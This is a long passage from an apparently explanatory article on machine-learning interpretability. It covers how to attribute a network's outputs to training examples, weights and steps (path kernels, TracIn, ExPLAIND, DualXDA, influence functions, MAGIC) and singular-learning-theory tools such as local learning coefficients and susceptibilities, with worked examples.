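*The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025) attributes differences in loss largely to the datasets, and notes that computer code is easier to predict than ordinary language because it is more regular. Simon and colleagues consider the origin of the scaling exponents unsettled. The architecture and optimiser may matter as well as the data, and no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings.

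Defenders of the gas analogy reply that newer theories depend on the data. Mean-field theory, which replaces the influence of all the other neurons on one neuron with an average, can describe networks that learn features. It takes the distribution of the training data as an input, so it predicts different internal representations for different data. The theory of Lauditi and colleagues, which follows outliers through training, is a mean-field theory of this kind.

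Critics answer that such a theory takes the data distribution as given and makes predictions from it, without explaining which properties of text or images lead to intelligent behaviour. Defenders accept much of this, and suggest that mean-field theory could later turn an independent theory of the data into predictions about networks. Karkada and colleagues do this in a limited way for kernel machines, where two measurements of an image dataset are enough to predict the test error. No comparably short description is available for the text that trains a language model. Pythia models learned the frequencies of neighbouring tokens within a few hundred steps, but those frequencies leave out most of what such a model goes on to learn.

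## How can one output be divided among training examples, weights and training steps?

Dataset statistics help explain a network's outputs in general, but not why it gave one particular output. To explain a single output, one can retrace the training run. Each step of gradient descent changes every weight by a known amount, which is a sum of contributions from individual training examples. Each weight change also changes the output. Adding up these changes in the output divides its final value among examples, weights and steps.

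### A model with two weights

Suppose we train the model f(x) = ax + b, with both weights starting at zero, on two examples whose targets y are 1 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 2. The loss is half the squared error, summed over the examples, and the learning rate is 0.1. At each step, an example with error e = f(x) − y changes a by −0.1ex and b by −0.1e.

At the first step the model outputs 0 for both examples. This is correct for the second example, so it changes neither weight. The first example has an error of −1 and raises both weights to 0.1. At the second step the outputs are 0.2 and 0.3, so the errors are −0.8 and 0.3. The first example raises both weights by another 0.08, while the second lowers a by 0.06 and b by 0.03. If training stops here, a = 0.12 and b = 0.15.

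With a = 0.12 and b = 0.15, the output at x = 3 is 3 × 0.12 + 0.15 = 0.51. A change to a changes the output by three times as much, and a change to b changes it by an equal amount, so we can trace the whole 0.51 back to a and b.

| Step | Example | Through a | Through b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 1 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
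| 2 | (2, 0) | −0.18 | −0.03 | −0.21 |
| Both | Both | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.51 |

The first example contributes 0.72 and the second −0.21. The first step contributes 0.40 and the second 0.11. All these divisions come from adding up the same table in different ways.

### The path kernel

The same bookkeeping works for any network that trains by gradient descent. Suppose first that the steps are so small that the weights move continuously, following dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). By the chain rule, the output at x then changes at the rate

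df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ(t) ∇f(x; θₜ) · ∇f(xᵢ; θₜ)

where ℓ′ᵢ is the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the output there. For half the squared error, this is simply the error. Adding up the changes over the whole run gives

f(x; θ_T) = f(x; θ₀) − Σᵢ ∫ ℓ′ᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt, where Kₜ(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θₜ) · ∇f(x′; θₜ)

Kₜ is the neural tangent kernel, computed at the weights at time t instead of the starting weights. Its integral over the training run is the path kernel. In the two-weight model, the kernel between x = 3 and x = 1 is 3 × 1 + 1 = 4, and between x = 3 and x = 2 it is 3 × 2 + 1 = 7. The example at x = 2 therefore moves the output at x = 3 more per unit of error than the example at x = 1.

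The formula comes from *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020). Domingos concludes that a trained network is approximately a kernel machine, which challenges the common view that deep networks succeed by learning new representations of the data.

That reading is open to two objections. In an ordinary kernel machine, each training example has the same coefficient for every new input, but Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* that the coefficients in the path-kernel formula depend on the new input. An ordinary kernel is also usually chosen before training, whereas the path kernel depends on all the weights the network passed through during training. Any features the network learned are in the kernel, so the formula does not rule out feature learning.

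The formula does suggest when a network will fail on new inputs. If the gradient at x is nearly orthogonal to the gradients at the training examples, every Kₜ(x, xᵢ) is close to zero and training hardly moves the output from its random starting value. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) examined this question in *Can neural networks extrapolate*, a response to Domingos. Their networks extrapolated perfectly in simple cases but failed on more complex tasks when the inputs were very different from the training set.

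### Steps of ordinary size

Real training moves the weights in discrete steps, and the gradient can change considerably within one step. Suppose a model has a single weight w and outputs w². It starts at w = 1 with a target of 0. The loss gradient is 2, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves w to 0.8. The output falls from 1 to 0.64, a change of −0.36. The output's gradient at the start of the step is also 2, and multiplying it by the weight change of −0.2 gives −0.4. Using the average gradient on the straight line between the old and new weights, which is 1.8, gives exactly −0.36.

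Bell and colleagues build their exact path kernel on this fact. They use each training example's gradient at the start of the step, because that gradient moved the weights, and they average the new input's gradient along the line. The sum equals the network's output for any step size. In practice, a computer approximates the average by evaluating the gradient at many points on each line.

They also obtain a kernel machine with fixed coefficients for classification with cross-entropy loss. If the final softmax and logarithm count as part of the network, the loss is minus the output for the correct class, so its derivative with respect to that output stays constant during training. The network must also give the same output for every input before training, which they ensure by setting the last layer's weights to zero.

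For a network with one hidden layer, trained on 3,000 artificial examples in three classes, using 100 points on the line for each training step reproduced the outputs to machine precision. The calculation for a small convolutional network trained on MNIST used 200 points per line. Using a single point per step, which amounts to using the formula for infinitely small steps, gave a poor match.

The first network's kernel values were not proportional to the distance between inputs, which may be surprising for a similarity measure. Some examples near the boundaries between classes counted slightly more than others in their class, probably because the network still got them wrong late in training. In most directions, the kernel's predictions also became more confident further from the training data, where a cautious method would be less confident.

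### Sampling the path with TracIn

An exact sum requires the weights from every step, which developers rarely keep. TracIn, a method that Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced in the same year as the path kernel, makes do with a few saved copies, or checkpoints. It estimates how much a training example z reduced the loss on a test example z′:

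TracIn(z, z′) = Σ_c η_c ∇ℓ(z; θ_c) · ∇ℓ(z′; θ_c)

The sum runs over the checkpoints c. If the product of the two gradients is positive, training on z lowered the loss on z′. The method uses the gradient at each checkpoint instead of the average gradient along the step. Users often apply it to only a few layers to save time.

These shortcuts can miss an example entirely. If we used the two-weight model's starting weights for both steps, the first example would get 0.80 of the output at x = 3 and the second would get nothing, because its error was zero at the start. The exact figures are 0.72 and −0.21.

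According to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024), the checkpoint formula assumes that training uses every example once between checkpoints. It can overestimate the influence of unusual examples with very large gradients. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that even the idealised version, which tracks every training step, assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time. Training real networks this way would be far too slow.

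### ExPLAIND and the tensor of influences

Most large networks train with AdamW, a variant of Adam with weight decay. It moves the weights along a running average of recent gradients, called momentum, and divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, extend the exact path kernel to this optimiser and to random batches. After N steps,

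f(x; θ_N) = f(x; θ₀) − Σₖ Σₛ φₛ(x) · ψₛ(xₖ) − Σₛ φₛ(x) · rₛ

The three vectors in the formula each have one entry per weight:

- φₛ(x) is the average gradient of the output at x along the line from θₛ to θₛ₊₁.
- ψₛ(xₖ) is the part of step s that came from training example k.
- rₛ = αₛλθₛ is the part that came from weight decay, where αₛ is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay.

The example's part of the step is

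ψₛ(xₖ) = Σᵢ αₛ,ᵢ wᵢ,ₖ ∇ℓ(xₖ; θᵢ) / (√v̂ₛ₊₁ + ε)

The sum runs over the steps i, up to and including s, whose batch contained example k, and wᵢ,ₖ is the example's share of that batch. The vector v̂ is the running average of squared gradients, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The factor αₛ,ᵢ shrinks in proportion to β₁^(s−i) as step i gets further before s, so an example keeps affecting the weight updates after the step that used it. With β₁ = 0.98, the value in one of the paper's experiments, a gradient's contribution to the running average of gradients halves after about 34 steps.

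Each dot product is a sum over weights. The individual terms form an array that Eichin and colleagues call the tensor of influences, with one number for every combination of training step, weight, training example, test input and output. For the output at x = 3 in the two-weight model, it consists of the eight numbers in the "Through a" and "Through b" columns. Summing over all weights and steps gives the influence of each training example, and summing over examples and steps gives the influence of each weight. Summing over only some of the terms can show, for instance, how one class of training pictures acted through one layer during the first hundred steps.

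The theorem also applies to any smooth function of the output and to the hidden activations. To explain why a network labeled a photograph "dog" rather than "wolf", one can divide the difference between the two scores in the same way.

A weight's influence in this sense is the effect of how training changed it, not the effect of its value. Staats and colleagues trained a network with its first two layers frozen. Those layers would have zero influence, although the network fails without them. Their random starting values appear only in f(x; θ₀) and in the gradients of the other weights. Loss change allocation, a 2019 method, also divides training progress among weights and steps, but Eichin and colleagues note that it does not connect the result to the training data.

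*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) also extends the path kernel to random batches, momentum and Adam. Its formula gives the output averaged over the random choice of batches, with an error proportional to the learning rate. It therefore describes a typical run, while ExPLAIND describes the run that took place. The formula's assumptions exclude ReLU. The ExPLAIND theorem also assumes smooth functions, but applying it to ReLU only requires a convention for the rare cases in which ReLU's input is exactly zero.

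### Testing the sums and the scores

Eichin and colleagues computed the sum for three small networks and compared it with the networks' actual predictions. The table shows how often the two agreed when the researchers evaluated the gradient at 10 or 100 points along each step.

| Network | Task | 10 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | Cats against dogs | 99.7% | 100% |
| Convolutional network | MNIST digits | 99.8% | 100% |
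| One-layer transformer | Addition modulo 113 | 74.8% | 100% |

The predicted probabilities also matched at 100 points. Because the theorem guarantees this, the match confirms that the program is correct and its numerical precision is adequate, but it does not show that the individual terms are informative.

ExPLAIND tests its terms by pruning. It ranks every weight of the MNIST network by the total size of its influence on the outputs, keeps the highest-ranked weights, and sets the rest to zero, leaving the output layer whole. With 70% to 99% of the weights removed, this method had similar test accuracy to a well-known version of magnitude pruning that retrains the network after each round, although ExPLAIND used no retraining. Its outputs also stayed closer to those of the original network at every pruning level. This is partly to be expected, because retraining lets a network drift from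 its original outputs while it recovers its accuracy.

The amount of computation required is the main obstacle to wider use. The grokking transformer in the next experiment has roughly 100,000 weights, 4,000 training examples, 115 outputs and 1,939 training steps, so its full tensor for a single input would contain nearly 90 trillion numbers. When only the influence of each layer is needed, summing the examples' gradients before taking the dot products avoids most of this work. Even so, computing the scores for two of the small networks took about 20 hours on a powerful graphics processor.

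Leaving out some training steps also helps. In a longer MNIST run, Eichin and colleagues ranked the steps by how much each one changed the loss on held-out images. They could drop the 40% that changed it least and still reproduce the network's predictions closely.

### The stages of grokking

The grokking transformer learned to add two numbers modulo 113. Training accuracy was nearly perfect by step 800, while test accuracy was still close to zero. Test accuracy reached 100% at step 1,939, when training stopped. Neel Nanda and colleagues had earlier divided such runs into memorisation, the formation of a general mechanism, and a final clean-up in which weight decay removes what the network memorised.

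Dividing the outputs by layer and step showed the last stage in more detail. During memorisation, the decoder, the last matrix, which turns activations into answers, had the largest influence. The influence of the attention layer and the linear layers after it then peaked, followed by a second peak in the decoder's influence. The embedding, which turns the input numbers into activations, began to matter only around this time, and its influence kept rising slightly as that of the other layers fell. The influence of weight decay grew along with that of the data, peaked near step 1,700, and was larger than the data's at the end. Eichin and colleagues infer that the middle layers first learned a general representation of the numbers, and that the embedding and decoder then adapted to it.

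They tested this by copying the attention layer and the first linear layer from the trained network into a new network whose other weights were random. The new network generalised within 200 steps and skipped memorisation. Copying only the attention layer had the same effect, and copying the layers from step 1,539 worked almost as well. This supports the view that the middle layers contain the reusable part of the solution, although it would also fit the three-stage account of Nanda and colleagues.

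In a second transplant, which tests the claim about the final stage more directly, Eichin and colleagues put the final versions of the embedding, second linear layer and decoder into copies of the network from earlier in training. This raised accuracy by more than 15%, while transplanting other combinations of layers lowered it. So the middle layers of those earlier copies already supported a better solution than their own outer layers could use.

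The scores also showed what the network had learned about the numbers. Early on, a training example influenced a test example most when their sums differed by a multiple of 2. The cycle then grew steadily longer. Near the end of training, the similarity between two test examples, measured by comparing their influences, closely followed a single wave that repeats every 113. The network had in effect arranged the answers in a circle, which suits addition that wraps around at 113. The circle fits the earlier finding by Nanda and colleagues that the neurons compute sines and cosines, but describes the result as one simple pattern.

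### A language model with 1.7 billion weights

Eichin and colleagues also applied the method to EuroLLM-1.7B, a multilingual model trained on 4 trillion tokens. They had 37 checkpoints from its first phase of training, but not the steps in between. So at each checkpoint they ran one training step themselves, on a new batch of 3,072 text sequences in 35 languages, mixed in the same proportions as the original batches. They then divided the resulting change in the loss on a separate batch among the model's weights. This took about 15 minutes per checkpoint on one GPU.

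The average change in loss was −0.000605, and the sum of the influences matched it with an average error of about 0.00000004, or less than 0.01%. Until about step 60,000, most of the improvement came from the projection layers that follow attention, first those near the input and then those near the output. After that, the attention layers and the middle of the network became more important. Weight decay on the output matrix lowered the loss in the first stage and raised it in the second. The effect of momentum changed sign from one checkpoint to the next.

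These figures are precise only for 37 simulated steps, which together lowered the loss by about 0.02. A language model's loss usually falls by several units over its training. The study therefore shows where learning was happening at those 37 moments, but it does not trace any particular output of EuroLLM back to its training text. Checkpoints cannot fully do this, because the stored momentum is a sum over many past batches and does not separate the contributions of individual examples.

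### From training images to pixels

ExPLAIND does not show which parts of the input mattered. Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024), in *DualView*, proposed a much cheaper way to find influential training examples, and combined it with input features in *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2025). Their method keeps the trained network up to its last layer, which turns an image into a list of features h. It replaces the last layer with a support vector machine, a classifier whose weights for each class c are a sum over training examples:

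w_c = Σᵢ λᵢ,c hᵢ, so the score for class c is w_c · h = Σᵢ λᵢ,c (hᵢ · h)

Each term is one training example's contribution. The coefficient λᵢ,c is positive or zero for examples of class c and negative or zero for the rest. It is exactly zero for most examples, so the explanation is short. Suppose a test image has features (1, 2), a training wolf has features (1, 1) and coefficient 0.5, and a training fox has features (0, 1) and coefficient −0.3. The wolf adds 1.5 to the "wolf" score and the fox subtracts 0.6, which leaves 0.9.

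DualXDA then divides each contribution among pixels. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards through the network, dividing it at every layer while keeping the total approximately constant. Running this once for the test image and once for the training image gives two heatmaps showing which parts of the two images the network matched.

In one case a network classified a picture as a wolf, but an ordinary heatmap showed that the eyes and snout counted against this answer. DualXDA traced this to training pictures of foxes with similar eyes and snouts. The same features counted in favour of "wolf" when the picture was compared with training wolves whose faces were clearly visible. The ordinary heatmap had combined these opposing effects into one number per pixel.

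The method is also fast because it compares only the last layer's inputs. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 of these and about 25.6 million weights. When Yolcu and colleagues attributed 2,000 test images from each of three datasets, DualXDA was, including preparation time, 175 to 520 times faster than the most efficient version of influence functions, another family of attribution methods. In an average ranking over seven quality tests, it came first among nine methods on a dataset of animal photographs, second on CIFAR-10 and fourth on MNIST.

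The method is faster, but its sum only approximates the network's output because it comes from the replacement classifier. Yolcu and colleagues found the two closely similar on all three datasets. A more basic limit is that the method takes the features as given. A training picture that taught the early layers to recognise fur gets no credit if its coefficient in the replacement classifier is zero, whereas ExPLAIND would include its effect on those layers.

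The heatmaps also depend on choices that the theory does not determine, including the reference colour against which each pixel's contribution is measured. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn* (2026) applied DualXDA to a vision transformer and to photographs that included gorillas. The usual calculation uses black as the reference, so black pixels get no relevance and a dark animal almost disappears from the map. Using each image's average colour instead solved the problem.

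### Exact sums and removed examples

An example's contribution to an output can differ from the amount by which the output would change if the model were trained without that example. We can see this in the two-weight model by subtracting an example's contribution from the output at x = 3 and comparing the result with the output after retraining without the example. If retraining continues until the errors vanish, the model becomes f(x) = 2 − x and outputs −1 at x = 3.

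| Training length | Example removed | Its contribution | Output after subtracting it | Output after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | (1, 1) | 0.72 | −0.21 | 0 |
| Two steps | (2, 0) | −0.21 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Until the errors vanish | (1, 1) | 20 | −21 | 0 |
| Until the errors vanish | (2, 0) | −21 | 20 | 2 |

The contributions of 20 and −21 add up to −1, but neither is a good estimate of the effect of removing an example. Training on each example moves the line towards that example's target and creates an error on the other. Over hundreds of steps, these opposing changes add up to large contributions that nearly cancel. If we remove the first example, the second never has an error, so its contribution goes from −21 to 0.

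AdamW adds another connection between examples because the denominator in the ExPLAIND formula contains the squared gradients of whole batches. Removing one example would therefore change the size of the steps that all the others cause. The theorem uses the denominators from the actual run and does not divide them among examples.

The division among weights also depends on a convention. If the output is the product ab and one training step moves both weights from 0 to 1, following the straight line between the old and new weights gives each weight half of the increase. If we instead move a first and then b, a gets none of the increase and b gets all of it. Bell and colleagues point out that both paths are valid and give the same total. The straight line has the advantage of treating all the weights alike, but the optimiser jumps to the new weights without following any path.

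Eichin and colleagues state that their scores are not causal explanations, and they tested how well the scores predict the effects of retraining. For MNIST, they retrained the network on 1,000 random subsets of the data and measured the correlation between the actual outputs and those predicted by summing the influences of the examples in each subset. ExPLAIND did about as well as TracIn. TRAK, which was designed to predict the effects of retraining, beat both, except that ExPLAIND did best when the subsets left out only 0.1% of the data. On the task of telling cats from dogs, the correlations were 0.06 for ExPLAIND and 0.05 for both TracIn and TRAK, so none of them predicted retraining well.

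## What happens to the network when its training data change?

An exact sum over the training path shows how each example moved an output, but not what the output would have been without that example. Retraining without the example gives that output directly, and requires a full training run for every question. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s for much smaller models, estimate that output from the trained model alone.

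### The influence function

Give each training example i a weight βᵢ in the loss, so that training minimises Σᵢ βᵢℓᵢ(θ), where ℓᵢ is the loss on that example. In ordinary training every βᵢ is 1, and setting βᵢ to 0 removes the example. The influence of example i on a quantity φ, such as an output or a test loss, is the rate at which φ changes with βᵢ. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, review the classical formula:

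I(i, φ) = −∇φ(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ*)

Here θ* is the set of trained weights, which the formula assumes to be at a minimum of the loss. The gradient ∇ℓᵢ describes how the loss on example i changes with the weights. Multiplying it by the inverse of H, the Hessian of the total loss, converts it into a change in the weights. For a gradient of a given size, this change is large in directions where the loss is flat and small where it curves steeply. The gradient ∇φ then converts the change in the weights into a change in φ. The minus sign is there because increasing βᵢ moves the network towards a lower loss on example i. Removing the example lowers βᵢ by 1, so the estimated change in φ is −I.

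The final multiplication is a sum over weights, so grouping its terms by layer divides the influence among layers exactly. However, nobody can invert the full Hessian of a large network. A common approximation, K-FAC, ignores the curvature between layers and builds each layer's curvature from two small matrices: A, the average of hhᵀ over the layer's input activations, and S, the average of δδᵀ over its backward signals. Since the gradient for a layer is δhᵀ, the layer's share of the influence becomes

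−(δ_φᵀ S⁻¹ δᵢ)(h_φᵀ A⁻¹ hᵢ)

where h_φ and δ_φ belong to the quantity being explained. Without the two inverses and the minus sign, this would be the layer's contribution to the neural tangent kernel. The inverse of A makes a shared rare direction count for more than a shared common one. In the two-pixel example, A has eigenvalues 1.9 along (1, 1) and 0.1 along (1, −1). Two inputs that both equal (1, 1) get an activation score of about 1.05, while two that both equal (1, −1) get 20.

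EK-FAC is a refinement that estimates the sizes of the curvatures more accurately, but it still treats layers separately. Kreer and colleagues point out that errors from such structural assumptions do not shrink with more data.

### Why a small example gives a large error

Suppose we fit f(x) = ax to the points (1, 1) and (2, 0), using half the squared error. The total loss is lowest where (a − 1) + 4a = 0, so a = 0.2. The Hessian is 5, and the gradient of the second point's loss is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. The influence of the second point on a is therefore −0.8/5 = −0.16, and the formula predicts that removing the point would raise a to 0.36. Removing it actually raises a to 1, because the line then only has to pass through (1, 1).

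With weight β on the second point, the exact solution is a = 1/(1 + 4β). Its slope is −0.16 at β = 1 and −4 at β = 0, but the formula uses the slope at β = 1 all the way to β = 0. Equivalently, it divides by a curvature of 5, although 4 of that comes from the point we are removing. Dividing by the remaining curvature of 1 gives the exact change, 0.8.

The error is large because the second point is half the dataset. With 100 copies of each point, removing one copy of (2, 0) raises a by 0.00161, and the formula predicts 0.00160.

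In neural networks, training also usually stops before it reaches a minimum, and the Hessian usually has no inverse. For instance, multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss has zero curvature in some direction. Researchers often add a small constant γ to every eigenvalue so that the inverse exists, but the answer then depends on γ.

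### TRAK and differentiation through training

TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the network with its linear approximation around the trained weights and applies the influence formula to that approximation. It uses a random projection to compress each example's gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, which reduces computation by shrinking the matrix to invert. It can also average the results over several trained networks to make them less dependent on one random seed, but the estimate is still first-order.

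Another response is to treat the whole training run as a function of the weights βᵢ and differentiate through it. Suppose we train the one-weight model for only two steps from a = 0, with a learning rate of 0.1. The result is a = 0.19 − 0.04β, which is 0.15 with the second point and 0.19 without it. The derivative is −0.04, so this method correctly predicts 0.19 after removal. The classical formula gives 0.27 because it assumes training has finished. If training continued to the minimum, differentiating through it would give 0.36 again, since an exact derivative still describes only small changes in β.

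Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, made this practical for large networks. Their method starts with the gradient of the output with respect to the final weights and works backwards through training. At each step, it computes how the examples in that batch affected the output through that step, then passes the gradient back to the step before. It saves a few training states and recomputes the others. Explaining one prediction takes about three to five times as much computation as training the network.

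The method describes one training run, with its starting weights and data order held fixed. It also needs training to respond smoothly to changes in the data, which is not the case for many standard training recipes. Ilyas and Engstrom found that starting the analysis after a few hundred training steps often solves this, but the data in those first steps then get no score.

The computation required rises with the number of predictions. Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass can handle a weighted sum of many predictions. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) use this in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* to reduce the computation. They measure a few well-chosen sums and estimate the scores for each prediction from them. On an image classifier and a language model with 92 million weights, this beat the existing methods they could run with the same number of passes.

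### Tests against actual retraining

The standard test, like the one Eichin and colleagues used, compares predictions with the results of retraining on random subsets of the data. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for guessing. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) applied this test in *Bergson* to GPT-2 fine-tuned on encyclopedia text, using 400 retrained models and 50 test passages.

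| Method | What it differentiates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The whole training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few segments of the run, with the curvature held constant in each | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The final model only | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The final model only, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

Ilyas and Engstrom report similar gaps. When they removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the best earlier method scored 0.25. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's scores fell as they removed more of the data, up to 20%, as expected of a straight-line estimate.

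Quirke and colleagues also tested the effect of removing selected training tokens. They took one of the models that Kyle O'Brien and colleagues had trained on filtered text and fine-tuned it mostly on text related to dangerous biology. They then removed the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked highest for their contribution to the model's biosecurity answers, and retrained. The loss on the biosecurity questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after removing a random 10%.

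These experiments concern fine-tuning or small image classifiers. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 86 and 152 million weights from scratch on equal parts web text and arithmetic. The training arithmetic included single operations and problems that multiply and then add, while the test problems add and then multiply.

When Lee and colleagues differentiated through all 30,518 steps of a run of the smaller model, the gradient grew by 0.4–0.5% with every step backwards. Even 0.4% growth per step multiplies the gradient by about 10⁵³ over the whole run, and 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the size of the gradient prevented the overflow, but the scores then correlated with retraining at only 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs. Over windows of 100 steps, the larger model's scores had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99. So the most accurate method available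 can explain a short stretch of pretraining, but not yet a whole run.

Even the accurate scores applied only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimiser, the rankings of the same blocks of text were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. But broader patterns carried over. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were more than twice as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the data overall, and equally common among the most harmful 5%.

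When Lee and colleagues deleted all the worked examples from a later stretch of training, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they deleted the same number of random blocks. Yet the average score of the worked examples was near zero. Part of the reason may be that the worked examples have the same format as the test problems. The deletion was also far too large a change for a first-order estimate to be reliable.

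### Flat directions and the local learning coefficient

Another way to deal with a Hessian that has no inverse is to study the whole region of weights around the trained ones. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes models in which many weight settings compute the same function. Suppose the network f(x) = abx should always output zero. Its loss is proportional to (ab)², so any setting with a = 0 or b = 0 gives zero loss. The data constrain the product ab, but every entry of the Hessian is zero at a = b = 0, so the Hessian doesn't reflect that constraint.

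The theory measures such constraints by volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, apart from a possible logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. If the loss is w², the allowed weights lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ = ½. If it is w⁴, λ = ¼, and a weight with no effect on the loss adds 0. A network whose d weights are all pinned down by parabolas has λ = d/2. For the loss (ab)², λ is ½, the same as for one constrained weight. A low λ therefore means that many directions leave the loss nearly unchanged.

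In Watanabe's theory, a Bayesian learner gives each weight setting a probability according to how well it fits n examples, and it favours the region with the lowest value of

nL + λ ln n

where L is the average loss there. Take one solution with a loss of 0.011 and λ = 50, and another with a loss of 0.010 and λ = 100. With 1,000 examples the learner favours the simpler solution, and with a million it favours the more accurate one.

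To estimate λ, Edmund Lau and colleagues sample weights near θ* with probability proportional to

exp(−τL(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²)

where τ controls how strongly the samples avoid a high loss and γ how strongly they stay near the trained weights. The estimate is τ times the average amount by which the samples' loss exceeds the loss at θ*. Each direction in which the loss is a sufficiently steep parabola contributes ½, as the theory requires. The samples come from a noisy version of gradient descent called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics:

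θ ← θ − (s/2)(τ∇L(θ) + γ(θ − θ*)) + √s ξ

where s is the step size and ξ is a vector of independent normal random numbers. Each step follows the gradient downhill, pulls the weights back towards θ* and adds noise.

In 2024, George Wang and colleagues refined the coefficient by varying only a chosen group of weights, such as one attention head. They can also measure the loss on chosen data, such as computer code, to estimate how tightly code constrains that head.

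### Bayesian influence functions and susceptibilities

Sampled weights can also replace the inverse Hessian in the influence formula. Instead of the value of φ at one set of trained weights, take its average over the samples. The rate at which this average changes with the weight on example i is the Bayesian influence function:

−Cov(ℓᵢ, φ)

If weight settings that have a high loss on a training example also tend to have a high loss on a test example, the two losses have a positive covariance, and counting the training example more heavily in training lowers the test loss.

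In the model f(x) = ax, with τ = 1 and no pull towards the trained value, the samples of a follow a bell curve with mean 0.2 and variance 1/5. The covariance between a and the second point's loss, 2a², is 4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the Bayesian influence is −0.16, the same as before. Kreer and colleagues show that the classical formula is the leading term of the Bayesian one whenever the Hessian is invertible.

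They tested the method on CIFAR-10, where it predicted the effects of retraining as well as EK-FAC did, within the margin of error. It did worse than EK-FAC on a fine-tuned Pythia model with 14 million weights, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling in language models. For the largest Pythia models, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC at scoring 400 passages against 18 queries, but they lacked the compute to retrain models of that size and check its accuracy.

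A susceptibility uses the same covariance to connect a change in the data with a part of the network. Suppose we replace a small fraction h of the training distribution with other text, such as legal documents. The loss becomes L + h(L′ − L), where L′ is the loss on the new text. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, define the susceptibility of a component C as

χ = −Cov(φ_C, L′ − L)

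where φ_C is the rise in the ordinary loss when only the weights of C move. It measures how the component's average loss responds to a small change in h.

L′ can also be the loss on a single token in a single context. If the value is negative after subtracting the component's average, changes to C that raise the overall loss also make this token less probable, so C helps to predict it. If it is positive, C hinders the prediction.

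### Structure in small language models

Baker and colleagues studied a transformer with 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads each, trained on a subset of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They computed the susceptibility of every head to 20,000 tokens from each of several kinds of text. They put the results in a table with a row for each token and a column for each head, and used principal component analysis to find its main patterns.

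The strongest pattern accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. Nearly all heads shared it, and it separated the starts of words from their ends. The second pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4% of the variance, but it distinguished the induction circuit, a group of heads that lets a model continue a repeated sequence. For example, if a text has mentioned "Prior Art" once, the circuit helps predict "Art" the next time "Prior" appears. Baker and colleagues checked this result against earlier experiments that had identified the five heads involved by disabling heads, and it held in all four training runs they examined. A third pattern matched heads that deal with closing brackets, though less cleanly.

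The method therefore recovered a known circuit without anyone specifying it, but it did so from a small part of the signal. Without the earlier work, it would have been hard to know that the second pattern was worth examining.

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, looked for finer distinctions in the Pythia model with 14 million weights. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context and grouped tokens with similar values into 510 clusters. Asterisks for multiplication and for italics fell into different clusters, as did an opening bracket in f(x) and one in a list of answers. Different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject, fell into the same cluster.

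Their explanation starts with the singular value decomposition of a matrix that holds the probabilities of the next token after every context in the data. Each singular value corresponds to a pattern in the text, and a token's susceptibility is a weighted sum of the network's responses to these patterns. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar susceptibilities.

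Gordon and colleagues compared the 510 clusters with the features that sparse autoencoders had found in a Pythia model with 70 million weights, and 259 of the clusters had a match. They also computed susceptibilities for the same groups of tokens in models with 31 million to 1.4 billion weights, and the groups stayed much more separate from their surroundings than random sets did. But when they searched the larger models directly, they found only 241 to 358 clusters, perhaps because sampling is harder in those models.

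Changing the training data is a stronger check than either comparison. *Patterning* (2026) used the second susceptibility pattern to reweight a small language model's training data from the start of training. The induction circuit formed earlier or later, depending on the direction of the change. In a separate task, checking whether brackets balance, the same approach selected between two algorithms by targeting their local learning coefficients. The pattern in the table was therefore connected to how the network learns, at least in these small cases.

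### Does sampling near one network represent training?

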